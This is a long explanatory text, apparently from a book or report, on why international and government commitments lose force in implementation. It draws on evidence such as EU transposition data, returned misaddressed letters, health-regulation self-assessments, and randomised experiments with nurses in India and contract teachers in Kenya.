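The Commission also estimates that the average state has adopted 1.1% of directives incorrectly. This figure is less reliable than the one for lateness, because a missing law is much easier to spot than a badly drafted one. The Commission was still checking many of the laws states had sent in, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final ruling. New proceedings over incorrect adoption rose from 40 to 92 in a year, which might reflect the Commission's workload as much as worse drafting.

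Even after a court ruling, states are slow to comply. As of December 2025, they took an average of 64 months to comply with single market judgments, against a target of 18, according to the European Commission. Most international commitments have neither a court nor a body like the Commission behind them, so these figures, if anything, understate the delays elsewhere. They also cover only changes to the text of the law, not how agencies apply it.

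### How gender policies evaporated

At the UN's conference on women in Beijing in 1995, governments adopted gender mainstreaming as their main strategy for equality between women and men. Ministries and aid agencies were to consider gender in every policy, programme and project, no longer only in separate projects for women. The commitment was ambitious but left open what an official had to do, which could mean anything from adding a paragraph to a project document to redesigning the project.

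Longwe (1997), in *The evaporation of gender policies in the patriarchal cooking pot*, argued that gender policies tend to evaporate inside a typical aid agency because they threaten the agency's own male-dominated traditions and would upset its comfortable relations with the governments that receive its aid. In Matland's terms, these are symbolic policies, because people endorse the wording but many of them resist what it would require.

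Evaporation, like the dilution in Oakland, can happen without a veto at any clearance point. For example, an agency's policy might give women an equal say over who gets water from new irrigation schemes. The country strategy might turn this into "women's participation", and the project document into a promise to consult women. The budget could then include no money for the consultations, and the final report could count the women who attended one meeting. If each of five documents keeps 80% of the previous one's content, only about a third of the original is left (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even though no single official removed much.

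Mukhopadhyay later reviewed three decades of feminist work in development in *Mainstreaming gender or 'streaming' gender away*, and wrote that most development institutions still needed constant reminders to do gender analysis. Some colleagues still had to be convinced that it made a difference.

Longwe offers an explanation and Mukhopadhyay draws on experience, so neither shows how much of the policy disappeared or at which step. Constant reminders fit Longwe's account of resistance, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that overworked staff forget whatever their managers don't ask about. Budgets, staffing lists and project documents can help distinguish these explanations. Resistance is more likely if an agency had money and specialists for the work but used them for something else, whereas if it never had them, the work could have failed without anyone resisting it.

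Project documents are the weakest evidence among these records, because an official can add the word "gender" in a minute. Spending is harder to fake, and so is employing a full-time specialist who can send a project back. Even perfect records would cover only the agency's outputs. Some feminist critics objected that, under mainstreaming, getting an agency's procedures right had been confused with changing women's lives.

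### Telling adaptation from dilution

Rewriting can also improve a commitment. A text written for 100 countries can't suit all of them, and some open terms stay useful longer than precise ones. *Convergent Flexibility* (2021) argues that trying to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies, although some kinds of flexibility lead to disputes.

There is also a democratic argument for rewriting. Hill and Hupe discuss Barbara Ferman's view that the gap between policymaking and implementation in the United States is one more legitimate check on power. Similarly, a parliament that narrows a pledge a minister signed abroad may be doing its job. The argument is weaker when an unelected official narrows the pledge in a guideline that few people read.

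To tell whether a change is adaptation or dilution, an observer should compare its results with what the full text would have achieved in that country, which may be much less than the text requires. Suppose a small regulator that adopted every task in a guideline would complete only 30% of them, because its staff would be divided among too many tasks. If it adopts half the tasks and completes 90% of those, it completes 45% of the original list. The shorter version therefore achieves more, provided the regulator didn't drop the most important half.

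How an agency uses the effort that a change saves also matters. The hypothetical regulator that put counterfeits first was still protecting people from pesticides, but one that leaves its laboratory idle isn't. Setting dates helps too. Jordan's regulator postponed the harder tasks but gave companies a timetable for them, whereas "all deliberate speed" set no deadline.

Finally, an observer can list all the changes and check whether they tighten or loosen the rules. If the changes were made only to fit local conditions, and each was equally likely to tighten or loosen the rules, the chance that ten out of ten would loosen them is 1 in 1,024. Assuming equal odds is unfair to a poor country adapting a text written for rich ones, since most of its good-faith changes will be cuts. But if the cuts mostly benefit the firms that lobbied for them, and remove cheap, unpopular duties as well as expensive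 ones, lack of money does not explain them well.

It can be hard to judge whether a domestic rule weakens an international commitment, as Oman's drug-safety rules show. Jordan and Kuwait require regular safety reports on both original medicines and generic copies, but Oman requires them only for the originals. Oman's rule appears weaker than the Arab guideline, which includes generics, but it may have cut mostly duplicate paperwork, because the maker of the original already reports on the shared active ingredient. One company employee in Kuwait told Garashi and colleagues that the EU doesn't require these reports for generics either. However, the original maker's reports wouldn't reveal a fault in how another company manufactures its copy. Settling the question would require checking whether Oman misses problems with generics that Jordan catches. Both countries keep their case reports on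 computer, so the comparison should be possible, though under-reporting in both would make it less reliable.

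## How agencies' capacity sets what a commitment delivers

In most of the cases so far, the text changed before it reached the agency, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss was due to the agency. Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014), in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, avoided this problem by choosing a task for which the international rule is the same everywhere. They posted letters to nonexistent addresses in 159 countries to see which came back.

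### Ten letters to each country

All 159 countries belong to the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that sets the rules for international mail. Its regulations require a postal service to return an undeliverable letter within a month of its arrival in the country. The country that sent the letter pays for the return.

Between December 2010 and February 2011, the researchers posted two letters to each of the five largest cities in every country. The city and postcode were real, but the business and the street were invented. If the street had been real, a mail carrier might have delivered the letter to somebody there, and the researchers couldn't have distinguished this from throwing it away. Each envelope asked in bold capitals for the letter to be returned, and held a single page so that staff had less reason to look for valuables. Postal workers couldn't ask the distant sender for a bribe,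 so corruption is unlikely to explain the results.

A year after the last posting, 59% of all the letters sent had come back, and 35% had come back within 90 days of posting. The implementation gap is therefore 41% if late returns count and 65% under the 90-day limit, which is more generous than the official deadline. High-income countries returned 85% of their letters overall and 60% within 90 days. Low-income countries returned 32% overall and 9% within 90 days. Twenty-one countries returned all ten letters, and 16 returned none.

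Ten letters are a small sample. If each letter's return is independent of the others, a postal service that returns 60% of such letters in the long run would return between four and eight out of ten about 90% of the time. Averages for groups of countries are therefore more reliable than the difference between a country that returned six letters and one that returned eight.

### What resources and management explain

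To find out why countries differed, Chong and colleagues treated a postal service like a factory that produces returned letters. Economists call the relation between a factory's inputs and its output a production function. Theirs was:

r × S = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

r is the share of the ten letters that came back, and S is the number of misaddressed letters the postal service receives. K is the service's capital, measured by its number of letter boxes, and L is its full-time staff. A is whatever makes the same staff and equipment more productive, mainly technology and management, and α is the weight of capital relative to labour. Dividing both sides by L gives the letters returned per worker, A × (K/L)^α, and the researchers compared this figure across countries.

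They had no count of misaddressed letters, so they assumed that S is proportional to the number of letters people post in a country. If two countries return the same share of letters, the one where people post more letters per postal worker therefore scores higher. The results below are for this output per worker, not the return rate alone.

The best predictor among the postal service's own resources was its postcode database. A sorting machine can detect a false street immediately if the database lists street names, but a person has to notice it if the database lists only towns. An increase of one standard deviation in the database's sophistication (roughly the typical difference between countries) was associated with 155% more output per worker, compared with 55% more for the same increase in letter boxes per worker. Postal inputs and technology together explained about 30% of the variation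 between countries. Some of the rest must be chance, because the samples were small.

Management seems to account for part of the rest. Chong and colleagues had no data on how postal services were managed, so they used experts' ratings of the whole public sector in about 100 countries. Output per worker was higher where governments hired people for their skills and merit. A one standard deviation increase in a broader score for professional, non-political administration went with 94% more output. Relative public pay didn't predict performance, whether measured by senior officials' salaries, average government wages or postal workers' wages. The data on postal workers' wages covered only 25 countries, too few to rule out a useful effect.

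This evidence doesn't prove that better management would bring more letters back, because the data compare countries at one time, and well-managed countries differ from others in many ways. When the researchers also accounted for income per person or college education, the effects of management shrank, and some were no longer statistically significant. They argued that this could be misleading, because countries may be rich partly through good management, and the management ratings are imprecise. Their argument is fair, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

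### Did the post offices lack ability, or not try?

In *Building State Capability*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) use the experiment with misaddressed letters to argue that many states fail because they can't carry out the policies they have adopted. They reason that all the countries had the same policy on these letters, so the difference in results must come from capability. But countries with the same policy can give it different priority. A postal service with too few staff might sensibly deliver its own citizens' mail first and let foreign letters with false addresses pile up.

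Chong and colleagues anticipated this objection. They point out that every country had agreed to return such letters and that the sender's country pays for the return. They also suggest that returning letters sent from the United States to local businesses may be one of the most productive things a postal service in a developing country can do. Countries that returned more letters also tended to do better on other measures, such as having less red tape and more households with running water. If returning letters were a waste of effort, we would expect well-run governments to neglect it.

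These replies weaken the objection but don't defeat it. The payment goes to the postal service, not to the clerk who handles the letter, so it gives the clerk no reason to deal with it. And well-run governments may keep even their minor promises, in which case we would expect the correlation under either explanation.

General state capability can't explain why Russia returned none of its ten letters. Andrews and colleagues put Russia in the "middle" band of an index of general state capability for 2012, along with Algeria and Uruguay, which returned all of theirs. Uruguay's took 54 days on average, about the same as Canada's. Russia was near the bottom of that band and Uruguay near the top, but El Salvador, just below Russia in the "weak" band, returned all ten letters in an average of 39 days. The Latin alphabet on the envelopes can't explain much either, since countries that use other alphabets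 did not do significantly worse once the researchers allowed for postal resources and distance.

Carelessness could explain why a postal service returned none of the ten letters, but it would have to be extreme. A service that lost 80% of such letters at random would still return at least one of the ten 89% of the time. A single practice, such as a sorting office throwing away all undeliverable foreign mail, would mean that none ever came back. The ten letters would then count as one observation, and one instruction from a manager might fix the problem.

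Sending registered letters to the same false addresses, or posting letters to them from inside the country, would help show whether the agencies that failed were unable to do better. A postal service that returned those letters but not ordinary foreign ones would have shown that it could do the job. Without such a comparison, the experiment is strong evidence that the same obligation produces very different results in different agencies, but weaker evidence that the agencies that failed could not have done better. Inability is most plausible in the poorest countries, where so few letters came back on time, and least plausible in Russia.

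The distinction between being unable and being unwilling is also less clear for an organisation than for a person. Chong and colleagues see the postal service's task as mainly one of monitoring, since somebody has to make sure the clerk puts the letter in the right container. The clerk can do this but doesn't try, and the postal service can't make the clerk try.

### What capacity consists of

Williams (2020), in *Beyond State Capacity*, distinguishes capacity, which is what an agency could potentially do, from performance, which is what it does. The returned letters measure performance. Capacity is harder to observe, so researchers usually assess the things that it depends on. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Capacity for Policy Implementation*, list personnel, financial resources, information systems and management practices, and add the agency's transparency, independence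 and accountability. For the invented pesticide pledge, it helps to separate staff from skills:

- **Money** pays for the laboratory and also for running costs such as chemicals and fuel.
- **Staff** are the inspectors who collect samples and the chemists who test them.
- **Skills** are what those people can do, such as recognising a forged certificate.
- **Information** includes a register of approved products and records of past tests, along with the computers to search them.
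- **Management** decides who does what, checks that they do it, and deals with the results.

*Mind the Gap* (Clube and Tomei, 2026), a brief based on a review of 67 studies of environmental policy in low- and middle-income countries, describes shortages of money, equipment, data and staff. Tight budgets limited local enforcement of forest policies in Malawi. Peruvian officials lacked vehicles and equipment to monitor mining, and a lack of data for modelling hampered a climate adaptation policy in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh. In Vietnam, the authorities had too few staff to enforce environmental regulations. The review searched for policies that had fallen short, so it can't show how often agencies with similar shortages succeed. It also uses the Vietnamese study as an example of a government that put economic growth ahead of the environment. Such a government has little reason to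 hire more inspectors, so a staff shortage can result from the low priority given to the environment as well as cause policies to fail.

The components can also limit one another. Suppose that the pesticide regulator has a machine that can analyse 500 samples a year, chemists who can handle 200, chemicals for 300, and inspectors who collect 60. It will test only 60 samples, and neither a second machine nor a course that makes the chemists twice as fast would raise that number. Hiring more inspectors could raise it to 200, and only then would training the chemists help. An evaluator could therefore find that the same course works well in one country and is useless in another.

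Capacity differs between agencies in the same country, and national scores hide much of that difference. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014, but Andrews and colleagues call the country's ability to deliver services such as health care, schooling and water "flailing" at best. The World Bank's *Rethinking state capacity* reports that Ethiopian public institutions range from hardly using interviews in recruitment to relying on them almost entirely. An agency's own record is therefore a better guide than its country's index rank to whether it will carry out a commitment.

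### Why training or equipment alone may not be enough

Donors who want to help an agency often pay for courses and equipment, which are easy to buy and count. *Systemic capacity building* (Potter and Brough, 2004) arranges an organisation's needs in four tiers: structures, systems and roles; staff and facilities; skills; and tools. A microscope is of little use without someone trained to use it, and that person needs a post, a laboratory, a job description and a supervisor who acts on the results.

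The World Bank was spending roughly $720 million a year on training in developing countries when its own evaluators assessed the results in *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008). They found that most trainees learned something, but only about half of the training substantially changed what people did at work or improved the country's capacity. The evaluators attributed the failures to trainees who didn't understand how to apply what they had learned, trainees who lacked the incentives or resources to use it, and courses that didn't address what the organisation needed. In Burkina Faso, for example, human resources managers learned to evaluate staff performance long before the government decided to introduce such evaluations.

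More than 90% of the trainees in the evaluators' survey called their courses interesting, so satisfaction was a poor sign of results. A cheap course that changes how half of its participants work may still be a good investment. The evaluation doesn't show whether these courses were, because the trainees who changed how they worked might have done so without them.

A randomised trial offers better evidence. *Can training improve organizational culture?* (2020) tested a new course on innovation for mid-level officials in Ghana's central government, taught as part of their standard training, and reports better organisational culture and performance 6 to 18 months later. The course was meant to change how officials worked in their organisations, so of the components above, it acted on management as well as skills. That may be why it succeeded where many technical courses had not.

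Management may affect whether officials want training at all. In a study summarised in the World Bank's *Building leaders and coalitions*, public servants' demand for training depended heavily on how well they thought their organisation was managed and little on the type of training offered, perhaps because people expect a bad manager to ignore their new skills. IGC (2025), a policy note that the International Growth Centre wrote for Jordan's government, advised against relying on training alone. It recommended that the government also consider whom the civil service recruits and how it manages and promotes them.

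Donors broadened the definition of capacity because early training programmes had disappointing results. Williams objects that some definitions now cover almost anything an organisation does. If capacity includes motivation, leadership and political support, then every failure counts as a lack of capacity, and the term no longer explains why an organisation failed. Williams also argues that an organisation is a group of people with different aims, often answering to several political masters, so we can't predict what it will do even if it has all the skills and equipment it needs.

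### Health emergencies, as countries and outsiders score them

For most international commitments, governments report on themselves and nobody runs a test like the returned letters. The International Health Regulations, which legally bind 196 states, are an exception because self-assessments can be compared with evaluations involving outside experts. The regulations require each state to develop core capacities, such as laboratories and surveillance, for detecting and responding to diseases that could spread across borders, and to report on them regularly. In 2014 only 60 countries sent in a self-assessment. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, several review panels found the self-assessments unreliable, so the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a voluntary evaluation in 2016, in which outside experts visit the country and score it together with local officials.

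Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, compared 108 pairs of scores from 93 states that had completed a self-assessment and an external evaluation in the same year. On a scale from 0 to 100, with 20 points for each of the five levels of capacity, the states' own scores were 13 points higher on average. The difference fell from 20 points, a full level, in 2016–17 to 6 points by 2022–23.

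This may reflect greater honesty, but it may also reflect other changes. The early self-assessments used a questionnaire without the five levels, which made the scores harder to compare, and the two sets of indicators later became more alike. Different countries also took part in different years. In the latest period, 25 of 28 indicators showed no statistically significant difference, but with only 22 evaluations, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The two scores also aren't independent, since an external evaluation begins with the country's own assessment. The researchers work for WHO, which designed both tools, though they acknowledge many of these limits.

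Countries scored themselves higher than external evaluators did by 11 to 12 points in both the low-income and high-income groups, and by 17 in the lower-middle-income group, with wide margins of error. These figures don't support the idea that poor countries exaggerate the most. In *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, Tsai and Turbat (2020) found larger differences in more developed countries when they studied the early scores. This may be partly because evaluators have little room to go lower when a country already gives itself a low score.

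Some of the disagreement probably comes from different standards. Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest that officials may give themselves credit for having a capacity, while outside experts ask whether it works. If a ministry has a written plan for tracing infections that nobody has used, officials could reasonably count it and the experts could reasonably mark it down. Tsai and Turbat found that human resources was the only area in which the two scores did not differ significantly in either year. They suggest this is because every country has health workers and a training programme for epidemiologists, whether or not there are enough of them.

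Self-reported scores are still useful for comparing countries. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations* found correlations between 0.51 and 0.79 when it matched self-reported items with outsiders' scores, so countries that rate themselves highly also tend to be rated highly by outsiders. Self-reports are less reliable for deciding whether a country has reached the required level.

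Evidence is mixed on whether higher capacity scores mean better protection. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of the years 2010 to 2016 in which a 10% higher score was associated with 14% to 20% fewer cross-border disease incidents. But according to Bishowkarma and colleagues, studies of COVID-19 found no clear association between either type of score and how countries fared. *Advancing IHR capacities in the DRC* notes that the United States, Australia and several EU countries report high scores, yet struggled with coordination, supplies and communication during the pandemic. Comparing scores with COVID-19 outcomes is unfair to countries with good health systems, however, because they find and count more of their infections and deaths. Low- and middle-income countries often lack money and adequate laboratories, so capacity surely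 matters to them. In richer countries, Williams's distinction between potential and performance seems more important.

WHO's monitoring also includes simulation exercises and reviews after real emergencies, which come closer to testing performance. Every state must maintain a national focal point, an office for urgent messages about outbreaks, and this was one of the three indicators on which self-assessments and external evaluations still differed significantly in 2022–23. As a cheap addition similar to the postal experiment, WHO could send each office an unannounced test alert at night and time its reply. A quick reply wouldn't prove that the country could contain an epidemic, but an office that never replied would have a serious problem, whatever score its government had reported.

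## How agencies' incentives undo a programme: experiments in India and Kenya

The returned-letter experiment could not distinguish post offices that were unable to do the job from those that didn't try. Two randomised experiments, with nurses in India and teachers in Kenya, come closer. The Indian experiment changed what nurses stood to lose by staying at home, and the Kenyan one changed who managed the teachers.

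### The principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different interests and whose work the principal can't fully see. For example, the head of a pesticide regulator wants inspectors to visit shops, but an inspector might prefer to stay at home and file reports of invented visits, which would look the same as reports of real ones.

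Suppose a day at home is worth $20 to the inspector and the fine for a false report is $100. If the inspector cares only about money, the threat works when the chance of a fine is above 20%. The inspector is fined only if somebody detects the absence and a supervisor then imposes the penalty. If the regulator detects 30% of absences and punishes all of them, the inspector goes to work. If it buys GPS trackers and detects 90%, but supervisors punish only one in ten of those caught, the chance of a fine is 9% and the inspector stays at home.

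Supervisors have reasons not to punish inspectors. They work with the inspectors every day, while an extra inspection benefits farm workers they never meet. Most government officials are agents of the level above and principals of the level below. A commitment has to pass through several of these relationships, from the minister to the agency's head, then to the supervisors and the inspectors.

### Front-line officials who ration their effort

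The inspector in this example is lazy, but hard-working officials can also depart from a policy, as the American political scientist Michael Lipsky explained in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969). He drew on research about police officers, teachers and lower-court judges in American cities, who deal constantly with citizens, work with a good deal of independence, and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. These officials often have too little time and information, face threats to their safety or authority, and answer to people who expect contradictory things.

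Overloaded officials cope by taking shortcuts. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight may arrest both people because there is no time to find out who started it. Judges who handle tens of thousands of cases a year decide on bail and sentences without knowing the defendant's background.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that these decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". In his account, many people enter such jobs with some commitment to public service, but large classes or caseloads make it impossible to work as they had hoped. Some leave, and those who stay tend to lower their expectations of themselves, their clients and what the policy can achieve.

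Suppose the pesticide inspector is responsible for 400 shops but has time for only 100 visits a year. If the inspector chooses the 100 shops nearest the office, the rule in practice applies only near the office, although no minister decided that it should. A bigger fine for missed visits wouldn't help, because the inspector has no more time to give. The effect of penalties therefore helps distinguish Lipsky's explanation, that officials are overloaded, from the principal-agent one, that they are shirking. Penalties should change what shirking officials do, but only more staff or fewer tasks will help overloaded ones. Many agencies surely have both problems.

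Lipsky concentrated on front-line staff. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* objects that he left out the discretion of senior managers, which can add to the confusion and shortages that front-line staff face. This matters for the Indian experiment, where officials one or two levels above the nurses made the crucial decisions.

### Time clocks for nurses in Udaipur

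A 2002–03 survey of 100 villages in Udaipur, a largely rural district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, found that the average household lived 1.5 kilometres from a public health facility and that nearly every small health centre had a trained nurse. But surveyors who visited every week found these centres closed 56% of the time. Only 12% of the closures occurred because the nurse was working elsewhere in the area. Villagers made more than three-quarters of their health visits to private practitioners and traditional healers, even though these cost more.

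*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports on an attempt to change this. Seva Mandir, a local non-governmental organisation (NGO), had already halved teachers' absence in its own schools by monitoring attendance and linking pay to it. It then offered to monitor government nurses. In January 2006 the district administration ordered every nurse to be at her centre on Mondays. Of the centres with a single nurse, 33 chosen at random were monitored and 39 served as controls, where the order applied but nobody monitored attendance.

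Each monitored centre got a tamper-proof machine that stamped the date and time. The nurse had to stamp and sign a register on the wall three times a day. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose a day's pay for every absence, and would be suspended after a second such month. Seva Mandir ran the machines and counted the absences. Government health officials decided which absences to excuse and controlled the nurses' pay.

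To measure the result, a field officer made unannounced visits and photographed the nurse if she was there.

| Nurse present on Mondays, single-nurse centres | Monitored | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

In July 2007 the monitored nurses were present on about 25% of Mondays, compared with about 35% for the controls. At its best, the scheme had achieved roughly the attendance it required, since nurses who came on half of the monitored days were not penalised. During the first period, the monitored nurses also came more often on other days, so they don't seem to have offset their Monday attendance by taking more time off later in the week.

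The early difference is less certain than the percentages suggest. After adjusting for the day of the visit, Banerjee and colleagues estimate it at 27.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 14.8. They report this as significant at the 5% level, but those figures imply a p-value nearer 6%. Field officers started visiting the control centres only in September 2006, and the averages imply that they made only about 20 Monday visits there in the first period. Finding the nurse on six of those visits would give the 30%, so chance on a few visits could have moved it by 10 points.

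Two other results support the view that monitoring worked at first. Over the whole period, the difference in single-nurse centres was 14.7 points, significant at the 5% level. In a separate experiment in 28 centres with two nurses, Seva Mandir monitored the second nurse three days a week in 16 centres. Those nurses' presence across all days was about 14 points higher than in the other 12 centres, but this difference also disappeared by the end.

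It is harder to say how much of its effect the scheme lost, because the monitored nurses' presence fell by 16 percentage points between the two periods while the control nurses' rose by 13. If the time of year caused that rise, the monitored nurses should have improved too, so the scheme lost the whole 29 points. If the first control figure was low by chance, the scheme had achieved less at first than it appeared to, and so lost less. In either case, the monitored nurses' decline from 60% in October to about 25% the following July suggests a real collapse.

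### How "exempt days" emptied the rule

Some absences were legitimate. If a nurse had to attend an official meeting or vaccinate children in a village, she could note this in the register as an "exempt day", which counted as a day present. In a month with four Mondays, a nurse could miss two without penalty, so if the other two were exempt, she did not have to come on any of them.

According to official records, in February 2006 the second nurse was present for the full day on about half of the monitored days, was exempt on 17%, and reported a broken machine on 3%. Her presence fell over the following months, but recorded absences did not rise because more days were recorded as exempt or as machine failures. As a result, very few nurses lost pay in the later months.

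A nurse could break a machine on her own. Some of the machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and nurses had told Seva Mandir that they would do this. But exempt days needed the cooperation of the nurse's superiors at the local health centre, who were supposed to check them. The district's chief medical officer also knew about the increase in exempt days, because Seva Mandir sent him graphs of it.

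Banerjee and colleagues asked the administration for its lists of exempt days, but the officials who kept them would not share them. The researchers confirmed that the number of official meetings had not risen. The increase in exempt days came from field activities, such as surveys and immunisation, which nobody could verify. Some of the nurses may really have been vaccinating children, but this is a weak explanation for the single nurses, whose exempt days also rose even though the district had ordered them to keep Mondays free of such work. Officials also accepted excuses that the head of the district health administration had earlier ruled out.

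The officials' position helps explain why they accepted the nurses' excuses. They could hardly refuse a scheme that came from the head of the district, but the nurses complained to them about it. Accepting the excuses let them keep the nurses quiet without breaking a rule, so the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining anyone. Villagers put little pressure on the officials, partly because the only politician with influence over the health service represented many villages with many other demands.

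The nurses behaved much as the principal-agent model predicts, coming to work while they expected to lose pay for being absent and staying away once they didn't. Although the machines had made absences more likely to be detected, officials made penalties less likely. Lack of skill can't explain the fall in attendance, since the nurses were as well trained in 2007 as in 2006. Overload doesn't explain it well either, because visitors to an open centre found fewer than one patient there on average. Lipsky's point about lowered expectations may fit better, since a nurse who sits alone in a centre all day has little reason to believe that her attendance matters.

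The number of patients at open centres did not rise even while the scheme was working. Villagers may have needed more than six months to notice the change, or they may have given up on public health care altogether. Many suspected the nurses of being interested only in sterilising people. The scheme therefore kept nurses at their posts without any sign of achieving its purpose, which probably made it harder to defend.

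In its own schools, the NGO Seva Mandir controlled both the monitoring and the pay, and Banerjee and colleagues describe that scheme as much more sustained. But those teachers worked in informal schools and had no government tenure, so the two schemes differed in more than who imposed the penalty.

### The same contract under an NGO and a ministry

The Kenyan experiment directly varied who managed the programme. In 2009 Kenya's government announced that it would pay for teachers on fixed-term contracts, outside the civil service. State primary schools were short of about 61,000 teachers, and a civil-service teacher earned $261 a month, so contract teachers were an affordable way to fill the gap. They might also work harder, since a school could replace them. Earlier experiments in western Kenya and in India had found that contract teachers raised test scores.

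In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018), Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested the idea in 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces. They randomly assigned 64 schools to a control group, 64 to receive a contract teacher under the Ministry of Education, and 64 to receive one under World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international NGO. The contract terms were the same under both. The programme ran from June 2010 to October 2011, and the same examiners tested pupils in all three groups in English and mathematics.

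Scores in the NGO's schools rose by about 0.18 standard deviations relative to the control schools, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to roughly the 57th. The effect in the ministry's schools was about zero.

| Method | NGO's effect | Ministry's effect | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final scores only | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03, not significant |
| Adjusting for each school's average score before the programme | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16, significant at the 10% level |
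| Comparing each school with its own earlier results | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20, significant at the 5% level |

The first row differs from the others because the ministry's schools happened to start with better scores. They ended slightly ahead of the control schools, but they had already been ahead. Bold and colleagues looked for signs that something had gone wrong with the random draw or the first round of tests and found none, so they treated the head start as chance and adjusted for it. This seems right to me as a matter of method,

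 but the finding depends on it. The adjusted results also leave out 14 schools that have no earlier scores.

### Why the ministry's teachers may have done worse

The ministry's schools were as likely as the NGO's to hire a contract teacher at some point (about 87% in both groups), but they kept the post filled for an average of 11.6 of the 17 months, compared with 13.0 for the NGO's. The ministry's teachers were more likely to have education beyond secondary school. They were also more likely to be friends or relatives of the school's teachers or management committee (67% against 37%), which might suggest favouritism. Neither the teachers' education nor these connections predicted how much pupils improved.

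Differences in management look more important. In interviews after the programme, 96% of the NGO's teachers and 85% of the ministry's said someone had come to monitor the school. The NGO paid salaries about two months late on average, and the ministry about three. When examiners checked, they found 73% of the NGO's teachers and 63% of the ministry's at school, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

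Of these measures, only late pay had a statistically significant link with test scores, and only at the 10% level. Each extra month of delay was associated with a gain that was 0.057 standard deviations smaller. If late pay caused the smaller gains, the ministry's additional delay of 0.9 months would account for about 0.05 standard deviations, or a third of the difference between the two groups.

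The other explanation is political. In October 2010, four months after the experiment began, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union wanted them to have permanent jobs at union wages. It filed a lawsuit and organised protests that ended in a national strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent.

This agreement did not cover the teachers in the experiment, but those who worked for the ministry could easily have thought that it would. Suppose a teacher expects an 80% chance of keeping the job after working hard and a 20% chance after doing little. That 60-point difference is a strong reason to work hard. If the teacher comes to believe that the union will win permanent posts for everyone, both chances might be 90%, and the reason disappears even though the wording of the contract has not changed.

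Some of the evidence fits this account. When asked whether the union had represented their interests, 38% of the ministry's teachers said yes, compared with 15% of the NGO's. Pupils of the teachers who said yes gained about 0.2 standard deviations less than other pupils. This would account for about 0.05 standard deviations of the difference between the ministry and the NGO (0.23 × 0.2), much the same as late pay, because only 23 percentage points more of the ministry's teachers felt represented. Bold and colleagues point out that the whole difference is also almost exactly 0.2, but the match is misleading for that reason.

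A second comparison suggests that the union dispute mattered more. In the ministry's schools, gains were 0.29 standard deviations smaller where the teacher had contact with the union, and 0.26 smaller where one of the 18,000 new teachers worked at the same school. The NGO's schools did not show this pattern. About a third of teachers were in each situation, so either one could account for roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or half of the difference between the ministry's and the NGO's schools.

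All this evidence is correlational. Bold and colleagues randomly assigned the manager, but not late salaries or union visits, and union representatives may have visited schools that already had problems. Both estimates for exposure are significant only at the 10% level. The interviews with 111 teachers took place after the contracts had ended, when the teachers already knew how the dispute had turned out. A referee also suggested a rival explanation, that contract teachers may have resented earning less than their colleagues, and resented it more when the same government paid both.

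The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of government from that of scale. World Vision managed one teacher in each of 64 schools, while the ministry was hiring 18,000 people. An NGO hiring on that scale might also have provoked the union.

### One government design that worked

Results varied a lot around the average for the ministry's schools. Bold and colleagues had also varied the monthly salary ($67 or $121), who hired the teacher (the school or central officials), and whether the school's management committee was trained to oversee the teacher. With two managers, this gave 16 combinations.

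The ministry's best combination was high pay, central hiring and a trained committee, which raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 70th percentile. The NGO's best combination was the same except that the school did the hiring. It raised scores by 0.81 standard deviations under the NGO but only 0.11 under the ministry. The ministry may have been better at hiring through its existing offices than at handing the job to schools.

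But each of these combinations covered only four schools, so one excellent head teacher could make a large difference. With so few schools, the usual statistical methods also tend to understate the uncertainty. The best of eight ministry results will also tend to be a lucky one. The 0.53 is a good reason to try that design again in a hundred schools, but it doesn't reliably predict the result.

The national scheme left out the training, which was expensive and took time, and its two-year contracts were not renewable, so good work could not earn a teacher another term. The closest match in the experiment was high pay and central hiring without training. Its estimated effect under the ministry was −0.25, well within the margin of error of zero. Bold and colleagues had no test scores for pupils of the national scheme's 18,000 teachers.

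Pressure from outside the ministry brought the national hiring forward, and the final tests took place a year later, so it would be unfair to say that the ministry ignored the evidence. Still, if it had waited for the results, it could have learned that its cheaper version was likely to disappoint. The experiment shows that the version Kenya's government ran in most schools did little, but not that the government was incapable of running such a programme.

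### Do government programmes usually do worse?

The results from one district in India and one ministry in Kenya may be exceptions, but Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, compared many evaluations of development programmes and found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or NGOs. The difference remained after controlling for the number of people in each study, which matters because governments tend to run larger programmes, and larger programmes tend to have smaller effects.

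Vivalt's (2019) slides on the same research cover 635 evaluations, 474 of them randomised, of 20 types of programme, from school meals to microfinance. Government programmes had effects 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller than programmes run by anyone other than governments, academics or NGOs. Programmes run by academics and NGOs had effects about 0.02 smaller than the same comparison group. The gap between government programmes and those run by academics and NGOs was therefore about 0.05 or 0.06, roughly a third of the gap in Kenya.

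This suggests that the Kenyan result is an extreme example of a real but fairly small tendency. It doesn't prove that government management is the cause. Governments may work in harder places or choose different programmes, for instance, and controlling for study size doesn't remove those differences. NGOs can also choose where they work, and may invite researchers to study the projects they are proudest of.

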